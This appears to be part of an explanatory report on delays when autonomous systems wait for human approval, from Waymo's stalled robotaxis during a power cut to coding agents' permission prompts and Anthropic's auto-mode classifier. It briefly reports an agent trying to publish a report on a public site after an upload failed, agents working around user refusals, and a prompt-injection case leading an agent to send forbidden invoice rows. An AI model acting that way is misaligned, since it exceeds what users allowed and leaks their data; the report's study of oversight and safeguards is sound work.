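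The timing of the requests seems to have mattered more than their total number. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced a request that took an agent 30 seconds, the work would have totaled about 58 hours, which 70 agents could finish in 50 minutes if they had nothing else to do. The figure of 70 agents is from two months later, and only some of them may have been able to take these requests. But a staff of that size could probably have handled the requests if they had arrived throughout the day.

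Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Each car may have behaved as its designers intended. It stopped and asked for help when it was unsure, which is a sensible policy for a single car on a normal day.

### Requests with a common cause

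The queue calculation assumed that requests arrive independently. That is reasonable when one car encounters a badly parked truck and another encounters a flooded street, but a power cut makes many cars send the same request at nearly the same time.

Suppose an operator clears two requests a minute and normally receives one. If a power cut makes 60 cars send requests at once, the first gets an answer after half a minute on average and the last after about 30 minutes. Ordinary requests keep arriving in the meantime, so the backlog takes about an hour to clear. If the same 60 requests had arrived at random over two hours, the operator would have received 1.5 requests a minute, including the ordinary ones, and the mean response time would have been only two minutes.

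Response times also stop being independent, because all the requests in a burst wait in the same queue. In the burst of 60 requests, about 56 wait longer than two minutes. On a normal day, each request has a 14% chance of waiting that long. If response times were independent, about 14 out of 100 cars would wait longer than two minutes, and there would almost never be more than 30. A response-time distribution fitted to normal days can therefore be accurate for any one car but badly underestimate the chance that cars block a whole district.

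Forecasting demand from past records has the same weakness. Waymo says in its letter that it plans staffing from records of requests by city and time of day and from projected trips and mileage. These figures can predict a busy Saturday evening, but not a surge in requests caused by a substation fire. Sharing agents between cities helps, since a local power cut doesn't increase requests from cars elsewhere. However, those cars also wait longer during the surge unless some agents are reserved for them.

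The outage also made each minute of waiting more harmful, because many stopped cars can close a junction, whereas one on an open street delays only the few drivers behind it. According to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have to free particular cars first. That would be difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car separately. Answering requests in order of arrival can also be a poor rule, because the car blocking the others may have been among the last to request help.

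By the earlier stopping rule, the power cut made waiting less worthwhile because the backlog lowered the hazard rate and the congestion made the losses from waiting grow faster. The quality gap was probably small anyway, since the cars could already treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. If the gap is 1 and each minute of waiting loses 1, asking is worthwhile only when the mean response time is under a minute. The operator in the example can average under a minute only if she receives less than one request a minute. A precaution that causes almost no loss on a quiet day can therefore do net harm during a surge, even if every answer is correct.

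### What Waymo changed

During the outage, Waymo paused its service in the area and told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began updating the whole fleet to give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also said it would revise its emergency procedures, work with the mayor's office on preparedness, and update its training for firefighters and police. The company had rolled out the fleet-wide updates by the hearing on 2 March 2026, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

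The update addresses the main cause of the backlog, because a car with information about the power cut should need fewer confirmations. But it also adds a risk, because the cars run the same software. If that software handles a certain kind of dark junction wrongly, many cars could make the same mistake on the same day. The confirmation checks protected against such mistakes. Their value depends on how often an agent corrected a car, and the company's account of the outage does not include that figure.

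At the hearing, supervisors asked about the agents in the Philippines. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product manager, answered that their location had "no implications" for the outage and that the company could add agents as demand rose. The first claim is plausible, because the extra distance adds little to the response time. The second depends on how quickly more agents can start. Suppose requests to the operator in the example jump to four a minute, and a second operator joins her half an hour later. By then 60 requests are waiting, and the two operators can only keep the backlog from growing. It won't shrink until requests slow down or a third operator arrives.

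When it released its findings, Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced that he would introduce a bill setting standards for latency, the location and qualifications of remote operators, and reporting. A latency limit would have done little about a queue in San Francisco. Reporting rules could do more if they covered full response times, including those in the busiest hours, and unanswered requests. A regulator would need those figures to judge whether 70 agents are enough for 3,000 cars.

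## Software agents that stop to ask for approval

An AI coding agent uses a large language model to edit files and run commands to complete a programming task. Computer-use agents do similar work in web browsers and office software. Both work in short steps, and control can pass to the user before, during or after any step. A coding agent may ask its user for permission hundreds of times in one session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). A robotaxi asks for help much less often, such as when it asks a remote operator about an occasional dark junction.

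### How control passes between user and agent

At the start of 2026, the default settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required users to approve every file write and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system). Users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out. The agent halted until the user answered. This is strategy H in the earlier notation, which has no time limit and no fallback.

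A user's approval can also cover future requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI let users approve a single action or grant permission that lasts for the session or longer.

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. The agent can read and search files without asking. It can also edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes later. A second language model, the classifier, allows or blocks every other action. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

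When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the decision goes to the user. This is a transfer-of-control strategy in which the number of blocks, instead of a time limit, triggers the transfer.

The agent can also stop to ask a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 500,000 completed turns, where a turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it stops. Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), get missing passwords or access (12%) and get approval for an action (11%). Claude sorted the reasons itself, so the percentages are approximate.

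Users can take control without waiting for the agent to ask. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, most often to supply missing technical context or a correction. Experienced users also let the agent run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, versus about 20% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to monitoring the work.

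When a user only monitors an agent instead of approving its actions, a slow reaction leaves a mistake in place rather than holding up the work. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute will often be too late to interrupt.

The last kind of transfer happens after the agent has finished. It submits its changes as a pull request, and a colleague reviews them before they become part of the shared code.

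### How long users take to answer

Nobody appears to have published a distribution of response times for approval requests in everyday use. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues timed 80 volunteers who each approved or denied 12 requests in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). The median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on what the prompt displayed. The volunteers were already looking at the prompts, so these figures don't include the time needed to notice a request and stop other work.

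*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap before the user's next message of any kind, across about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex. The hazard rates in the table are averages calculated from the paper's percentiles.

| Time since the previous event | Share of next messages sent by then | Average hazard rate since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 minutes | 50% | 0.50 per minute |
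| 20.6 minutes | 90% | 0.084 per minute |
| 13.9 hours | 99% | 0.003 per minute |

The mean gap was 46.7 minutes. An exponential distribution with that mean would have a median of 32 minutes, so a constant hazard rate fits these gaps poorly, as it does email replies. A user who hasn't written for 20 minutes has probably left her desk.

These gaps differ from approval times because many of them include reading a finished answer and thinking of the next task, which takes longer than approving a command. But the figures also leave out requests that nobody answered, since a gap counts only if the user eventually wrote again. The developers were also recording their own group's work, which may not resemble other people's.

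For each Codex command, Zhu and colleagues also measured the surrounding time that the program didn't report as execution. This time can include waiting for approval. The median was 0.13 seconds, and for 1% of commands it was ten seconds or more. Nobody can read and approve a command in 0.13 seconds, so most of these commands evidently ran without waiting for a person.

Published efficiency figures can leave out long waits. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, excludes idle periods longer than two minutes from its measure of time efficiency. The same rule would exclude more than 95% of the waiting time that Zhu and colleagues recorded.

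Developers could collect the missing data fairly easily. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can log the wait for permission separately from the time a command takes to run. To estimate the distribution of waits properly, an analyst would also need to keep the prompts that users never answered and treat them as right-censored.

### Waiting for a reviewer

The evidence on pull requests is better. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about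 twice as many to handle.

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored waited about 15% longer for a first human review than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They then took about 20% longer to be merged or closed after that review. The comparison doesn't prove that AI authorship caused the delay, since the AI-authored changes may have been more complex in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

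In 2025, the time from first commit to merge rose to about 66 hours or more for the slowest tenth of merged pull requests. That figure fell in early 2026, largely because the company had begun to send more changes through automated review and ask people less often. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Human reviewers hadn't become faster. Among pull requests that still got a comment, the slowest tenth took about 73 hours or more in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

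He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure leaves out many defects, particularly those nobody has noticed yet.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI developers' public repositories and found that there, too, people were less likely to review pull requests with traces of AI. They reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, and the rate for those with them was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for most of it.

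### The share of time spent waiting

Suppose an agent needs 60 minutes to do a task and stops 12 times for an answer, waiting 2.5 minutes on average. The waits add up to 30 minutes, so the task takes 90 minutes and the agent spends a third of that time waiting. If a new model works twice as fast but asks the same questions, the work takes 30 minutes and the waits still take 30, so the agent spends half the time waiting.

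| Speed of the agent | Work | Waiting | Total | Share spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 33% |
| 2 times | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 50% |
| 4 times | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 67% |
| 10 times | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | 36 minutes | 83% |

If waiting for approval takes a third of a task's total time, doubling the agent's speed makes the task only 1.5 times as fast, and no increase in the agent's speed can make it more than three times as fast. As agents get faster, waiting takes up a larger share of the total time, so developers gain more from reducing the number of approval requests or the time people take to answer them.

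The average of 2.5 minutes also applies only if the user stays nearby. If response times were independent and followed the gaps in the TraceLab data, each request would have a 10% chance of waiting more than 20 minutes for an answer, and the chance that at least one of the 12 did would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. An agent that asks often is therefore likely to stop at least once while its user is at lunch or in a meeting.

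### Four ways to shorten the delay

Suppose that in each 2.5-minute response, the user takes two minutes to turn to the request and half a minute to decide. The table compares the options by applying one change at a time to the original 60-minute task. The number of questions in each row is invented, so the totals illustrate how each method works but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Assumption | Time spent waiting | Total | Main cost |
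|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group requests | Three groups of four | 12 minutes | 72 minutes | Early requests wait for later ones, and the user may approve a whole group without checking each item |
| Ask before starting | The agent can foresee eight of the 12 questions, and the user is still present | 14 minutes | 74 minutes | Some questions turn out to be unnecessary, and some answers go out of date |
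| Continue on unaffected tasks | Two minutes of other work available during each wait | 6 minutes | 66 minutes | A late answer can make some of that work useless |
| Approve classes of action in advance | Nine of the 12 requests fall into approved classes | 7.5 minutes | 67.5 minutes | A class may include actions the user would have refused |

Grouping approval requests in fours saves time because the user interrupts her other work three times instead of 12. It works only if the agent has something else to do while a group fills up. Otherwise, the agent holds the first request while waiting to add questions it can't ask yet. The user might also refuse the first request in a group, which could make the other three irrelevant.

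Some agents ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission requests. This suggests that they review plans more carefully, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with, which could explain part of the difference.

A plan is most useful before the work starts, when the user is still at the screen. Vague instructions and missing access made up 25% of the reasons Claude Code stopped, and an agent could often raise those at the start. Many other questions depend on what the agent finds later, such as a failing test.

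An agent that keeps working while it waits must track which tasks depend on the missing answer. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) describes a system that runs safe actions while the user is still supplying information and holds back unsafe ones until it receives a final signal to commit. When the answer arrives, the agent must also work out whether it changes anything already done. *Async-RBench* (2026) tests the same skill with 200 tasks in which results arrive from helper agents, rather than a person, while the main agent is busy.

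The agent could also assume that the user will approve and keep working in a separate copy of the project while it waits. If she refuses 3% of requests and each refusal discards 2.5 minutes of work, the agent loses less than a minute in total, on average, over 12 requests. With a refusal rate of 39% for plans, it would lose about a minute on average for a single plan with the same 2.5-minute wait. Working ahead is therefore reasonable for routine requests whose effects stay inside the copy.

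Approving a class of actions in advance removes the wait for every action in that class. Electric Elves users did the reverse, setting constraints that listed what an agent could not do alone. Deciding which actions to approve is difficult. Anthropic reports that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. Auto mode sets such rules aside so that its classifier can check those commands.

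Even a narrow rule can fail when the harm comes from a combination of steps. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. A rule that allows the agent to send files to the auditor would permit this, although the user prohibited sending the rows.

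*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares such rules with a sandbox, a closed environment in which the agent can act freely. A sandbox limits the damage only if it is configured correctly. According to the paper, screening by risk is the only approach claimed to combine few interruptions with high security, but no product was found using it in May 2026. Anthropic's auto mode now does something close to this. In a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, auto mode's classifier missed 17%.

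### Fast approvals and careless ones

A short response time can mean that the user has stopped reading. In Anthropic's test, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands.

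The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers who were. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. The decline during long sessions is probably more reliable than the overall refusal rate, although testers who saw more prompts may have differed in other ways.

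Other studies suggest that people give many approvals with little attention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts when tired or short of time. Quick, repeated approvals may therefore reflect habit more than trust.

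Hossain and colleagues' study is especially useful because it measured both time and errors. Half of its requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Median decision time | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact details of the action | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% | 87.5% |
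| The same facts, organized around the action's overall effect | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% | 85.8% |

More information slowed decisions and reduced unsafe approvals. The last two rows suggest that better organization can improve both speed and accuracy, but with 20 people per prompt, the difference in unsafe approvals could be due to chance.

The value of a slower prompt depends on how common unsafe requests are. Suppose one request in 100 is unsafe, the error rates in the table still hold, and the median times are close to the averages. Replacing the short description with the best prompt would then add about 28 minutes of reading per 100 requests and prevent about 0.3 unsafe approvals. Preventing one unsafe approval would therefore take roughly an hour and a half of extra reading and result in 19 extra refusals of safe requests. That is worthwhile for commands that could delete a customer database,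 but not for commands that reformat a file.

Users can therefore make worse decisions as prompts accumulate and better ones when they take time to read. A team that measures only response time will favor prompts that people dismiss quickly. It can also measure decision quality by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that a careful user would refuse, as in Anthropic's study. These tests have to be rare, because every extra prompt adds to the fatigue they are meant to detect.

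### What an agent should do when nobody answers

An agent will eventually ask a question while its user is asleep. It can then go ahead without an answer, stop, or take a step that the user can undo. Developers disagree about which should be the default.

The case for going ahead, which underlies the strategy H(T)A, is that users nearly always say yes. Suppose going ahead gains 1 if the user would have approved the action and loses L if she would have refused it. If unanswered requests are like answered ones, users would have approved 97% of them, so going ahead is worthwhile on average when L is less than about 32. Many routine commands meet this condition, and waiting until morning could waste a whole night of work.

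The main objection is that silence isn't consent, since the user may never have seen the prompt. The 97% figure also includes approvals given without reading, and the testers' results suggest that people would have refused some of those requests if they had read them. Even if the agent predicts the user's answer correctly, she may have wanted to make the decision herself, as users of the early Electric Elves assistants did.

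Anthropic instructs auto mode's classifier to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and not to treat one approval as permission for similar actions. For most of the dangerous actions it missed in testing, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said earlier as consent. Treating silence as approval would make this kind of error routine. It would also help attackers, because instructions hidden in a web page could get an action approved by having the agent ask when nobody is there.

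*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent on a long task pause, notify the person by email or chat, and resume once they approve. Some products treat a missing answer as a refusal. In Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, an action doesn't go ahead if the automatic check can't finish, according to Anthropic's documentation. Claude Code ends the run if it reaches its limit on blocked actions and has no way to ask a person.

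Stopping can also do harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database at night may leave an application unusable until someone responds in the morning. The stalled robotaxis in San Francisco similarly blocked streets while they waited for confirmation. Frequent stops can also lead users to turn off the checks, and a strict default then no longer protects them. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

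A refusal doesn't necessarily stop an agent. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. If silence counts as refusal, the agent needs a rule for whether it may try another way or must skip that part of the task.

The third option is a reversible step, such as saving an email as a draft or making changes on a separate code branch. Like postponing a meeting, it keeps the work moving and leaves the decision open. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions were irreversible, so this option should often be available. Developers also seem to want reversible steps. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, in more than half of the responses they wanted agents whose work is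 limited in scope, visible or reversible.

This option is weak because an agent can misjudge what is reversible. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt. If it had succeeded, someone could have deleted the page, but not any copies that readers had already made. Claude also made the 0.8% estimate itself, from the context of individual actions, so the estimate could leave out harm that comes from several steps together.

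If the user doesn't answer, the best default is a reversible step, provided someone has checked in advance that she can undo it. For other actions, the choice depends on whether a wrong action or a delay would do more damage. A database deletion should wait even if the wait is expensive. Before moving a database, the agent should prepare a safe point at which to stop partway through. The prompt can also tell the user what the agent will do if she doesn't answer, such as leave its changes on a separate branch at six o'clock. Her silence may then be deliberate, but the agent can treat it as a choice only if it has evidence that she saw the prompt.
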